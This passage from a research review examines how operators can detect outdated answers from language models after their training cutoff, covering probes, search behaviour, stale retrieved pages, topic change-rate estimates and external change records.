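False alarms were most frequent for the kinds of post where conflicts were most common. The Mistral probe flagged 29 percent of the non-conflict questions about heads of state and 26 percent of those about chief executives, compared with 6 to 13 percent for the other kinds. It seems to have learned mainly which kinds of post tend to produce conflicts, and little about which individual questions do.

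### Why the two studies disagree

An AUROC of 0.95 in one study and 0.47 in the other looks like a contradiction, but the two probes have different tasks.

| | Elbadry and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Names a year after the cutoff | Names no date |
| Positive case | The post changed hands after the cutoff | The model prefers the older name but favours the newer one when given a date |
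| Negative case | The post hasn't changed hands since the cutoff | Every other handover |
| Activations from | First token of the answer | Last token of the question |
| Layer | Best of all layers | The layer where copying activations from the dated question changed the answer most often |
| Models | Six tuned models | Four base models |
| AUROC | 0.83 to 0.95 | 0.47 to 0.66 |

The year in the question probably explains much of the difference between the two probes. It gives the first probe information about elapsed time, which the second can't get from an undated question. The first probe also predicts a property of the post itself, which can depend strongly on the kind of post, while the second predicts how a particular model ranks two names, which varies greatly between models. Of the 1,287 handovers that were a conflict for at least one of the four models, only 6 were conflicts for all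 four.

The negative cases in the second study also make the task unusually hard. All four models preferred the older name for slightly more than half of all handovers, which would be about 700 of the 1,337 test questions. Only 32 to 87 of these count as conflicts. The rest don't meet the other conditions, often because the model has learned little about the newer name. A probe that perfectly recognised outdated preferences would therefore produce hundreds of false alarms. Its AUROC would be only about 0.75, since it couldn't rank the conflicts above the other outdated preferences.

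Leakage between training and test data probably explains little of the gap. When Hossain and colleagues allowed questions about the same subject in both sets, the AUROC rose to between 0.60 and 0.69, still far below the drift probe's. Elbadry and colleagues split their data by fact, which is almost the same as splitting by subject because their 1,342 facts concern 1,334 different organisations and places. The choice of layer and token may matter more, but neither group tested the other's setup.

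Neither result measures what an operator needs to know, whether the answer to an ordinary undated question is stale or correct. The drift probe's high AUROC is for predicting a different label, on questions that supply the year. The conflict detector's low AUROC comes from a test that counts only a small subset of outdated answers as positives and includes many other outdated answers among the negatives.

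### Probes after a model update

A probe depends on the exact activations of the model it was trained on, so it can stop working when the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the probes fixed while updating the models in twelve ways. The probes monitored harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and the boundary between safe and unsafe requests. The benchmark covered 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training run.

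Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, barely affected the probes. It lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3 percent of cases and never took it below 0.70, Duan's threshold for an unusable probe. Fine-tuning with small add-on weights caused drops of that size in 43 to 54 percent of cases and left 13.75 percent of the probes unusable. The effect also depended on the probe's task. Large drops occurred in 57 percent of cases for personal data but only 8 percent for safe and unsafe requests.

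Most of the information was still in the activations but was encoded differently. Probes retrained on the updated models typically recovered 98 percent of the lost performance. Another repair needed no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. In a follow-up test of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them.

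The benchmark included no drift probe, and mapping an updated model's activations back to the old ones could make such a probe less accurate. Restoring the old behaviour is the right goal for a probe that detects harmful requests, because a harmful request stays harmful after an update. But whether a fact has changed since the cutoff depends on the cutoff. If a developer fine-tunes Llama-2 on news from 2023, the model may learn that Shapiro is governor of Pennsylvania, and the governorship should no longer count as changed. The mapping could restore the probe's old score and produce a false alarm. An operator would instead need to train a new probe on labels based on the new cutoff.

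## Does web search or retrieval remove the problem in deployed assistants?

Web search and retrieval reduce the problem but don't remove it. An assistant with these tools can give an answer newer than its training text, but only if it searches, finds a current page and uses that page instead of an older answer. Any of these steps can fail, and the user may still get a fluent answer when one does.

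In the notation of the log claim, the answer now depends on the retrieved documents, D, as well as on the question and the random numbers:

A = f(X, D, U)

A new document can therefore change the answer to an old question, but most assistants decide whether to search before they have any documents. That decision depends only on X and U, so the log claim still applies to it, and a change in the fact doesn't by itself make a search more likely. Retrieving documents for every question avoids this problem, but makes answers slower and more expensive.

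### When the assistant doesn't search

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, audited the search decisions of five commercial models, each with its vendor's own search tool. Half of the 400 multiple-choice questions asked for widely known facts, such as which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half asked about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. To the researchers' knowledge, all five models had training cutoffs before those dates. Every question included "not enough information" as an option.

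GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92 percent of the news questions, but each searched on only 2 of the 200 textbook questions. Access to search raised accuracy on the news questions from 37 to 83 percent for GPT-5 mini and from 24 to 83 percent for Grok 4 Fast.

Mistral Small returned usable responses to 191 news questions but did not search on 152 of them. Of those 152, it chose "not enough information" on 90, answered 42 correctly and got 20 wrong. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39, so its low score came mainly from not searching.

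To summarise such patterns, Pathirage and Srijomkwan define a net awareness score:

NAS = (aware − unaware) / n

A response counts as aware if the model searched and answered correctly. It counts as unaware if the model didn't search, unless it gave the correct answer for a reason that a second language model accepted. All other responses count as neutral. The score ranges from −1 to 1. GPT-5 mini scored 0.72, Grok 0.73 and Mistral −0.51.

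Scores were lower on questions without a time cue such as "2025" or "recent". Of the 200 news questions, 117 had one. GPT-5 mini scored 0.83 on these and 0.58 on the rest, while Grok scored 0.85 and 0.57. Search rates were also lower without a cue, falling from 98 to 82 percent for GPT-5 mini, from 99 to 77 percent for Grok, and from 34 to 2 percent for Mistral. Users often leave such cues out. But the audit did not test the same questions with and without a cue, so some of the gap may have other causes.

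The audit is also limited to small or older models, with one run per question. The indicator meant to show whether Gemini 2.5 Flash had searched didn't work, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku is unverified. Mistral and Grok received an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini did not. Grok is therefore a fairer comparison for Mistral than GPT-5 mini is, and Grok searched more than four times as often as Mistral.

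The audit's main limit as evidence about stale answers is that its questions concern new facts, not changed ones. As with the economic figures that Qian and colleagues used, the model has no earlier answer to repeat, and it can often detect that it lacks information. Without search, the five models chose "not enough information" on 43 to 77 percent of the news questions but on at most 0.5 percent of the textbook questions. When a fact has changed, the model already has an old answer, so it may well have more trouble deciding to search, but the audit didn't test this. Pletenev and colleagues provide some evidence against it. They found that GPT-4o's search decisions tracked whether a question's answer could change, and a model that searches for that reason doesn't need to detect a gap in its information.

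### When the search finds outdated pages

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HOH*, tested what happens when old and new pages exist side by side. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, extracted the facts that had changed, and turned them into 96,124 questions. One changed fact was basketball player Russell Westbrook's move from the Los Angeles Clippers to the Denver Nuggets. They also built a mock search engine containing both the current and earlier versions of each article.

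When the search engine ignored dates, the top five results included a page with the outdated answer for 88 percent of questions and a page with the current answer for 87 percent. When it ranked older pages lower, the outdated answer appeared in the top five for only 50 percent of questions, but the current answer also appeared less often, for 70 percent.

A model that receives both versions still has to choose between them. Ouyang and colleagues told the models the current date and when each passage was last modified, and instructed them to prioritise the most current information. The table shows results for two passages at a time. The remaining responses expressed uncertainty.

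| Passages supplied | Llama-3.1-70B correct | Llama-3.1-70B wrong | Qwen-2.5-7B correct | Qwen-2.5-7B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current and irrelevant | 93.2% | 4.1% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Current and outdated, newest first | 90.1% | 6.2% | 42.1% | 34.3% |
| Current and outdated, oldest first | 75.1% | 14.0% | 70.0% | 8.5% |

An outdated passage did more harm than an irrelevant one in both models, but Llama did better when the current passage came first, while Qwen did much better when it came last. An operator who switches models could therefore make outdated answers more common without changing the search.

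The models did worst when the search returned an outdated page and no current one. They frequently gave wrong answers in that case, but more often said they didn't know when the search returned neither kind of page. Ouyang and colleagues describe the wrong answers as confident, meaning that a model answered instead of expressing uncertainty. They didn't measure token entropy, so the result doesn't show what a confidence monitor would have recorded.

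If a search tool starts returning outdated pages where it used to return nothing useful, the share of "I don't know" answers falls, which looks like an improvement on a monitor that tracks refusals. Non-response rates have fallen as chatbots have gained web search. The EBU quotes the news-rating company NewsGuard, which measured a drop from 31 percent in August 2024 to 0 percent in August 2025 on its own questions about topics in the news.

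In the mock search engine, the outdated passages come from earlier versions of the same Wikipedia article, so they often differ from the current text by only a few words. Outdated pages on the real web vary more. Some may be easier to recognise as old, while others have no reliable date.

### When an outdated page replaces a correct answer

Retrieval can also make an answer stale when the model would have answered correctly from memory. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, studied this with 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform rules. One such reversal came in 2024, when the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies.

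In the first test, twelve models answered without any documents. On 87 recent medical reversals, accuracy ranged from 61 percent for Qwen2.5-7B to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 87 percent. On 33 older reversals, it ranged from 88 to 100 percent. The two sets contain different questions, so the recent ones may be harder, but the better models had clearly learned the newer advice in most cases.

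The researchers then added one outdated document and measured how many correct answers it overturned:

P = answers that are no longer correct with the document / answers that were correct without it

For GPT-5.5, the document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers, or 89 percent. The rates were much lower in the other fields: 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 for platform rules. These samples are small, and it is unclear why medicine was so different.

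In the main version of the test, the "document" was a single sentence labelled "most current", and the prompt included an instruction to follow it if it conflicted with prior knowledge. A model that repeated the old advice was therefore following instructions. Ahmed and colleagues don't state the exact prompt for GPT-5.5, so the 89 percent may largely reflect that instruction.

The researchers also ran a more neutral version on two small models, which gave the document's year but no "most current" label and no instruction to follow the document. The outdated document still overturned 30 percent of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B and 37 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 66 and 75 percent with the instruction. These lower rates are probably closer to those in ordinary retrieval, although a real search usually returns several pages that may disagree. In a control test on six open models,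 a matching current document never turned a correct medical answer into an incorrect one, which supports the view that the outdated content caused the errors.

Supplying dates helped little. For 50 reversals, the researchers showed a model the same old document twice, once with a date on which the advice still applied and once with a later date. Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. The low counts without that statement don't necessarily mean the models reason poorly about dates, because a guideline from 2015 may still be valid in 2026. A model also needs to know that the advice has been withdrawn, which it can't work out from the two dates alone.

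An operator can try to remove outdated pages before the model receives them. Ahmed and colleagues ranked pages by a score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × s

Similarity measures how close the page is in meaning to the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest page in the collection to 1 for the newest, and s is 1 if the page explicitly states that one piece of advice replaces another. With accurate dates, this ranking lowered the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in tests with two models on medicine and law. For GPT-4o on medical questions, the share fell from 62 to 53 percent, so most of the problem remained. With wrong dates, the ranking never put the current page first. A wrong date can give an outdated page up to half a point more than the current one, which is hard to offset when both pages are equally similar to the question.

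### Public cases

Deployed assistants have given outdated answers about very prominent facts. In the EBU study, Copilot named Francis as the current pope on 30 May 2025, even though the same answer gave the date of his death, 21 April 2025. ChatGPT's answer about the pope cited an irrelevant source, the Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle.

ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office, the German broadcaster DW reported. Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, citing a BBC article from 2006. Journalists found these errors by checking the answers against what they already knew. Their prompts asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which may have led some searches to less suitable pages.

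More recently, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment for asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

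When asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, noted that the chatbots sounded equally confident whether or not their answers were up to date. TRT Haber doesn't report whether they searched before answering, so the error could have occurred at any of the three steps.

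A much smaller test shows that switching on search doesn't guarantee a current answer. For Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, a reporter asked three chatbots a handful of questions. Claude had search enabled but still named the iPhone 17 series as the newest after Apple had announced the iPhone 18 Pro. It correctly described a new feature of Apple's latest phone software, though, so an assistant can be current on one question and out of date on a closely related one.

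None of these cases shows how often stale answers occur. The EBU study found significant accuracy problems in 20 percent of responses, but that figure combines invented details with outdated information. Full Fact's schedule of 22 questions a day for each of five chatbots over 70 days would yield about 7,700 answers. TRT Haber mentions only a few stale ones and reports that the chatbots usually answered correctly. The testers also chose the questions, so even an exact count wouldn't give the rate in normal traffic.

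Public cases probably also give a skewed picture of which facts go stale, because almost anyone would notice an assistant naming the wrong pope, but few people would notice a dose limit that has since been revised. In all of these cases, the people who found the error knew the correct answer or looked it up. This doesn't prove the companies' own monitors missed the errors, because companies rarely publish what their monitors detect.

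### What the log gains

When an assistant can search, a monitor can also record whether it searched, what it searched for, which pages it received and how old they were. But the assistant can still give outdated answers. Suppose users ask 100 questions whose answers have changed since the training cutoff. If the assistant searches on 80 of them, finds a current page for 56 and uses that page correctly for 50, then 50 of the 100 answers are still outdated.

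| Why the answer is stale (invented figures) | Answers | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant didn't search | 20 | None beyond the missing search |
| The search found only outdated pages | 24 | The dates of the pages |
| The assistant had a current page but gave the old answer | 6 | A page that contradicts the answer |

The last six should be the easiest to catch, because an automatic check can compare each answer with its own sources. Copilot's answer about the pope even contradicted itself.

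A rule that flags old sources would catch some of the 24 answers based on outdated pages, such as the one from the 2006 article. It would also flag many correct answers, since old pages are often still right. Asking a model to judge whether pages are outdated is also unreliable. When Ahmed and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether medical advice was still current, it labelled all 87 outdated items as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones.

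The operator also has to check that the log is correct. The code in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's audit recorded a Gemini search whenever the model returned any response. A dashboard built on that indicator would have shown a search rate of 100 percent, even on textbook questions.

The 20 unsearched answers are the hardest to find. The log shows no search for these answers, but it also shows none for most correct answers to textbook questions. GPT-5 mini skipped the search on 198 of 200 such questions, and it answers 99 percent of them correctly without search. A missing search is therefore a useful warning only if the operator also knows which questions' answers tend to change.

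## Can the change rate of query topics serve as a warning signal?

Change rates can warn an operator that a growing share of answers is at risk of being stale, but they can't show which answers are stale or whether a particular fact has changed. The operator assigns each logged question a change rate, combines the rates with the time since the training cutoff, and tracks the expected share of stale answers. This requires no labels for individual answers, because the rates are based on how often similar facts have changed in the past.

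The log claim still holds, because the estimate depends only on the questions, the date and a table of rates.

### The formula and an invented example

A topic's half-life, h, is the time it takes for half of its correct answers to change. If every answer in the topic has the same constant chance of changing at any moment, the share that hasn't changed after a time t is 2^(−t/h). The expected stale share adds up the changed part of each topic, weighted by traffic:

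S(t) = Σ wₖ (1 − 2^(−t/hₖ))

Here wₖ is the share of questions about topic k, hₖ is that topic's half-life, and t is the time since the cutoff. A topic with change rate λ has a half-life of h = ln 2 / λ, so a rate of 0.17 changes per year gives a half-life of about four years.

Suppose 80 percent of questions have answers with a half-life of 50 years, 15 percent have a half-life of 4 years, and 5 percent have a half-life of 6 months. One year after the cutoff, the expected stale share is about 7.2 percent. If the fastest-changing group then grows to 10 percent of traffic and the most stable group shrinks to 75 percent, the expected stale share rises to about 10.9 percent.

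| Half-life (invented figures) | Answers changed after one year | Contribution with an 80/15/5 mix | Contribution with a 75/15/10 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1.4% | 1.10 points | 1.03 points |
| 4 years | 15.9% | 2.39 points | 2.39 points |
| 6 months | 75.0% | 3.75 points | 7.50 points |
| Expected stale share | | 7.24% | 10.92% |

The estimate also rises when the mix stays the same. With the original mix, it reaches 11.3 percent two years after the cutoff.

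The model's confidence need not change in either case. Time alone doesn't affect it, and a shift in the mix of topics changes average entropy only if the model is more certain, or less certain, about the growing topic than about the others. Elbadry and colleagues found that entropy barely distinguished changed posts from unchanged ones. An embedding monitor could detect the shift in the mix, but it would react just as readily if users moved from asking about football coaches to asking about birthplaces, which lowers the expected share of stale answers.

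If an assistant can search, the operator can limit the count to questions it answered without searching. Suppose, with the original mix, the assistant searches on 90 percent of questions about the fastest-changing topic, 30 percent of those about the middle one and none of the rest. If every search leads to a current answer, the expected stale share is 3.1 percent. If a software update then lowers the search rate for the fastest-changing topic to 40 percent, the estimate rises to 5.0 percent. The rise would be a useful early warning, because fewer searches put more answers at risk of being outdated.

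### Rates from past changes

The most direct source of rates is a database that records when each answer became correct and when it stopped being correct. With a constant rate, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the number of changes divided by the total time observed:

λ = changes / years observed

Suppose an operator has ten years of records for ten posts. Five posts got a new holder once, after five years, and the other five kept the same holder throughout. That makes 5 changes in 100 years of observation, so λ is 0.05 per year and the half-life is about 14 years. An operator who looked only at completed terms would find an average length of five years and a half-life of 3.5 years, because this method ignores the answers that have lasted longest.

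Some systems for cleaning up fact databases already use change rates. *HALO* (2025) predicts a fact's half-life from the past intervals between updates and discards the fact once its estimated validity falls below a threshold.

Many questions concern facts with no recorded history. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a model to predict from a statement's wording alone how long it will stay true. They turned each question and answer into a sentence (for example, one naming Vanness Wu as a judge on a television talent show) and added the word "lasting" and two blanks. BERT, a small language model from Google, processed the sentence, and a classifier used BERT's representation of the blanks to choose among 13 durations. The main training set contained 11,708 Wikidata facts with known dates. On questions from real Google searches,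 the best version came within three years of the true duration 65 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for always guessing the average.

Zhang and Choi then tested whether these predictions could correct the confidence of an outdated system. Their test set had 322 questions with known answers for 2018 and 2021. They report that the answer changed between those years for 157 questions, or 48 percent. The test set contains only questions whose answers depend on time, so this share doesn't apply to search queries in general.

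They multiplied the system's original confidence, c, by the predicted probability that the fact's duration, D, is at least as long as the time since training, m:

adjusted confidence = c × P(D ≥ m)

If an answer had a confidence of 0.90 and a 60 percent chance of lasting three years, its confidence would drop to 0.54. They applied this to T5, which answered from memory, and DPR, which used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They also ran two comparisons. In the first, they lowered the confidence of every answer by the same amount. In the second, they set it to zero for only the questions whose answer had changed. For the AUROC below, correct answers are the positive cases.

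| Confidence used | T5 calibration error | T5 AUROC | DPR calibration error | DPR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.766 | 0.433 | 0.629 |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.757 | 0.259 | 0.627 |
| Adjusted for predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.765 | 0.235 | 0.654 |
| Zero for changed answers | 0.116 | 0.749 | 0.172 | 0.708 |

The adjustment roughly halved the calibration error but barely affected the ranking. Lowering every answer's confidence equally, by an amount also derived from the duration model, achieved 63 percent of the calibration improvement for T5 and 88 percent for DPR. Predicted durations therefore seem better at correcting average confidence than at identifying individual stale answers. This is encouraging for the expected stale share, which is also an average.

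Telling a model the date and letting it decide when to hold back worked less well. Zhang and Choi told GPT-4 its cutoff and gave it a current date 20 months later. It referred to its cutoff or its lack of current information on 95 percent of the questions whose answer had changed between 2018 and 2021, but also on 79 percent of the others.

### Rates from a language model's judgement

An operator can also ask a language model how often an answer changes. The classifier that Pletenev and colleagues trained on EverGreenQA only separates changeable from permanent answers, which isn't enough to set half-lives, because share prices change faster than prime ministers. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) provides finer labels in RecencyQA, a dataset that sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes, from answers that change within an hour to answers that never change.

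These labels are classifications by Llama 3.3 70B, not measured rates. The model classified each question 13 times, and its most frequent choice became the main label. In a check of 240 questions, the majority label from three human annotators matched the dataset's label 76 percent of the time, or 81 percent when neighbouring classes also counted as matches.

For 1,121 of the questions, the change rate depends on context. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change several times a day during the Games and not at all between them. However, Piryani and colleagues also put a question in this group whenever Llama's 13 answers varied, so some of these questions may simply be hard to classify.

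The best of six other models, Gemma 3 27B, chose the exact class for 52 percent of questions and came within one class for 79 percent. An error of one class can greatly distort the estimated share of changed answers. If a topic's true half-life is three years but the classifier's label implies one year, the estimate after a year is 50 percent instead of 21 percent.

Models were especially poor at adapting the change rate to circumstances. The researchers gave Gemma the same question with two contexts that called for different change-rate classes. With examples in the prompt, Gemma chose the right class for 47 percent of questions in the first context and 45 percent in the second, but for only 15 percent in both. A monitor that relied on such a model might use much the same rate during an election campaign as in a quiet year.

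### Rates from edited web pages

Change rates measured on web pages mostly reflect editing. In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) studied how long a search assistant can safely reuse a stored answer. They collected 8,072 questions in five classes, downloaded the pages that a search returned, and checked them again after about 1, 12 and 24 hours and after 7 days. They fitted a half-life for four of the classes from the observed changes.

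| Class | Half-life |
|---|---|
| Timeless, such as historical facts | 22 days |
| Slow, such as company and policy facts | 16 days |
| Medium, such as news and finance | 15 hours |
| Fast, such as live scores and prices | 3 hours |
| Real-time, such as traffic and weather | 30 seconds (assumed) |

These numbers would be misleading in the formula. A half-life of 22 days for historical facts would imply that more than 99.99 percent of such answers had expired after one year. Pages change for many reasons that don't affect the answer, including new layouts and view counters. A small language model reviewed 396 changed pages and judged that only 34.3 percent of the changes would have made a stored answer wrong. For timeless questions, only 1 of 22 changes would have done so. Counting only that fraction of changes raises the half-life for timeless answers to about 480 days, but this is still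 far too short for historical facts and rests on a single case.

Gaps in the data can also distort the rates. In the study, some live scoreboards blocked automatic downloads, so the fast class at first appeared to change less often than the medium one. The check after seven days corrected the order.

Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, found a similar problem in the revision history of 107 Wikipedia articles. The median lifetime of an article's opening sentence was 43 days, compared with about ten years for an entry in the box of basic facts beside the text. Karhade counted a new version as a change if its embedding was far enough from the old one, so a reworded opening sentence could count as a change even if its facts stayed the same. The change rates used to calculate the expected stale share should therefore come from structured entries or dated answers.

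### How much the estimates vary

Even studies that compare answers directly produce very different rates. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared the official answers to time-sensitive questions from five popular question sets with those an automatic search found in July 2025. The last column below gives the half-life that would produce each result if the rate were constant.

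| Question set | Released | Outdated answers | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 37% | 12 years |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 64% | 4 years |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24% | 15 years |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 37% | 5 years |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 28% | 4 years |

Zhang and Choi's 322 questions also come from Natural Questions. Their result of 48 percent in three years implies a half-life of about 3 years, a fifth of the figure in the table. The difference is probably due to how the questions were selected. Each of Zhang and Choi's questions came with a previous and a current answer, so every answer had changed at least once, while Jiang and colleagues let a language model pick any question whose answer might change. About 10 percent of the answers from the automatic search also failed a manual check. SelfAware includes questions from older datasets, so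 its release date understates the age of its answers.

This uncertainty affects the size of the expected stale share more than how it responds to a changing mix of topics. If all half-lives in the invented example were twice as long, the estimate after one year would be 4.3 percent instead of 7.2. If they were half as long, it would be 11.3 percent. The shift towards the fastest-changing topic would still raise the estimate by 57 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second, compared with 51 percent in the original example. An operator can therefore trust a sudden rise in the estimate more than the estimate itself, provided the rates are roughly in the right proportion to each other.

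### At risk is not the same as wrong

The expected stale share measures exposure, so it also counts questions whose answers have changed but which the model answers correctly. T5's results are indirect evidence that this happens. When Zhang and Choi set T5's confidence to zero for every question whose answer had changed, its AUROC fell from 0.766 to 0.749. Moving only wrong answers to the bottom of a ranking can't lower its AUROC, so some of T5's answers to those questions must have been correct for 2021.

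The estimate can also be too low. The formula counts every fact that hasn't changed since the cutoff as safe, but models sometimes give an answer that was already outdated by the cutoff. van Adrichem and colleagues asked versions of OLMo2 about 18 recurring facts, each in three wordings. Some answers were current as of the model's 2023 cutoff, while others had been correct once but were already outdated by then.

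An average can also be far from the true value when many users ask about the same fact. Suppose the 5 percent of questions with a half-life of six months all concern one interest rate. After a year, the formula assigns them 3.75 points, but their true contribution is either 0 or 5 points, depending on whether the rate has changed. Estimates are more reliable for topics where users ask about many facts that change independently.

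### When the rate isn't constant

The formula fails for elections and other scheduled changes. At Llama-2's cutoff, Wolf was finishing his second term as governor of Pennsylvania, and the state's constitution barred him from a third consecutive term. A half-life of four years gives a 5.6 percent chance that the answer would change within the next four months. Anyone who knew the rules could have predicted the change with near certainty. Scheduled reviews of medical guidelines and annual changes to benefit rates cause similar errors. An operator can enter known dates by hand, but must then keep a calendar for every important topic.

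Karhade tested whether rates stay constant by fitting a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. It gives the share of answers that haven't changed after time t as

exp(−(t/τ)^κ)

where τ sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the rate is constant and the curve matches the half-life formula. If κ is below 1, an answer becomes less likely to change the longer it has lasted, and if κ is above 1, it becomes more likely to change. In the Wikipedia data, κ ranged from 0.17 to 0.70 in every group in which changes occurred. In simulated patient records, it was below 1 for nine of ten groups. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, at 1.48, which fits the fixed schedules on which doctors give them.

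A group that mixes fast-changing and slow-changing facts can produce these low values even if no individual fact becomes more stable with age, because the fast ones change first and mostly slow ones remain. Suppose half the answers in a topic have a half-life of six months and the other half have one of 50 years. After five years, 53 percent of all the answers will have changed. A constant rate equal to the average of the two groups' rates would predict 97 percent. Splitting topics more finely reduces this error, but leaves fewer past changes from which to estimate each rate.

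### Slow facts with serious consequences

A rare change to an important fact adds little to the expected stale share. In the medicines assistant example, the new painkiller limit lowered accuracy by 4 points. If such limits have a half-life of 50 years, the 50 painkiller questions per 1,000 add only 0.07 points to the expected stale share one year after the cutoff.

An operator could give dangerous topics more weight by multiplying each term by the harm of a stale answer. If a wrong dose limit counts a hundred times as much as a wrong football coach, the painkiller questions noticeably affect the total. But the weighted total would still rise slowly with time, whether or not this particular limit had changed. The weights are also a matter of judgement and can't be determined from logged data. At best, the rates and weights can help an operator choose which answers to check.

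### Wrong cutoffs and wrong topics

The formula also needs the date when the model's information ends, which developers sometimes report inaccurately or don't publish. Cohere gives July 2024 for Command R+, but *LLMLagBench* detected partial cutoffs in May 2022 and February 2023. If a model's information ends 17 months earlier than the operator assumes, the expected stale share in the invented example rises from 7.2 to 12.6 percent.

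The true cutoff may also be later than the stated one, by up to a few months. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may become unreliable, without guaranteeing that the training data contains nothing later. The weights cannot contain information from after the release date, so an operator can calculate the estimate for several possible cutoffs up to that date and report a range.

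Topic classifiers add another error. If a classifier mistakenly puts 3 percent of the most stable questions into the fastest group, the estimate in the example rises from 7.2 to 9.0 percent. An operator can measure such mistakes by having someone check the topics assigned to a sample of questions, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A constant error rate would have little effect on the trend, but new kinds of questions may change the rate and create a false alarm.

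### The lack of a field test

No published study appears to have tested an expected-stale-share monitor on a live query log. Mansoor and colleagues' system uses the same half-life formula to decide when to reuse an answer, but they tested it by replaying benchmark questions in a simulation. The system was supposed to reuse an answer only if the estimated risk that it was stale was at most 10 percent. On DailyQA, a separate set of questions about current events, the version with fixed half-lives reused 25 percent of answers, and 16 percent of those were wrong because they were out of date. A more complex version that also used features of the pages and questions did worse on EvolvingQA, another separate set, where 29 percent of the answers it reused were stale. Rates from one set of questions can therefore underestimate the risk in another.

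By a rough check, Zhang and Choi's duration model predicted too little change on average in their experiment. If it had predicted the right amount, it would have lowered average confidence about as much as setting the confidence of the changed answers to zero. It lowered it only 59 percent as much for T5 and 57 percent as much for DPR.

Part of the reason may be that Zhang and Choi ignored how long each answer had already been correct. They compared a fact's whole duration with the three years since training, but training ends partway through that duration. An answer that lasts four years in total seems safe for three years under their rule. If training ended at a random point in those four years, the answer would have a 75 percent chance of expiring within the next three.

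## Which outside signals show that an answer has actually changed?

Only information that arrived after a change can show that it happened. An operator can get such information from published records of changes, newer answers to the same question, users' corrections, and people who check a sample of answers.

The limit β ≤ α + δ still applies, but δ now covers everything the monitor receives, including the outside source. Suppose a feed reports 70 percent of changes within a month and never reports a change that didn't happen. If nothing else in the log changes, δ is 0.70 for that month. An alarm with a 2 percent false-alarm rate can then detect at most 72 percent of changes within the month, whatever method it uses.

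### Change records

A change record is a dated entry that gives a fact's new value, such as an edit to Wikidata, a regulator's notice or a product's release notes. The operator subscribes to feeds of these records and reduces each entry to a subject, a relation and a value. The operator then checks whether logged answers about the same subject and relation give the old value. For example, Anne Hidalgo left office as mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026. The subject is Paris, the relation is "mayor", and any later answer that names her as the current mayor is stale.

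In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) used 98 pairs of statements to show that text similarity is a poor way to find contradictions. Statements that contradicted the original had an average similarity of 0.81 to it, while those that repeated it averaged 0.80. A contradiction can alter less text than a rephrasing does, as when a port number changes from 8000 to 8080. Yadav instead uses a fixed rule in which a newer statement replaces an older one if they have the same subject and relation but different values.

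On four small sets of software questions, an assistant that had to answer gave the outdated value 15 to 40 percent of the time with ordinary retrieval and at most 3 percent with the rule. Yadav's company develops the system. The test statements followed fixed templates, so the rule would probably do worse on ordinary prose. It also doesn't suit relations with several correct values, such as committee membership, where a new member doesn't necessarily replace an old one.

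Wikidata publishes its edits in real time, so most of the delay comes from waiting for someone to make the edit. But *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that an edit may also correct an error or be vandalism. An operator therefore has to confirm that an edit reflects a change in the world before treating older answers as stale.

Watching web pages produces even more false alarms. When Mansoor and colleagues compared answers built from pages downloaded a day apart, only 17 percent of the detected page changes led to a wrong answer. Checking a page also usually means downloading it again, because only 11 percent of servers gave the standard "not modified" reply that makes this unnecessary.

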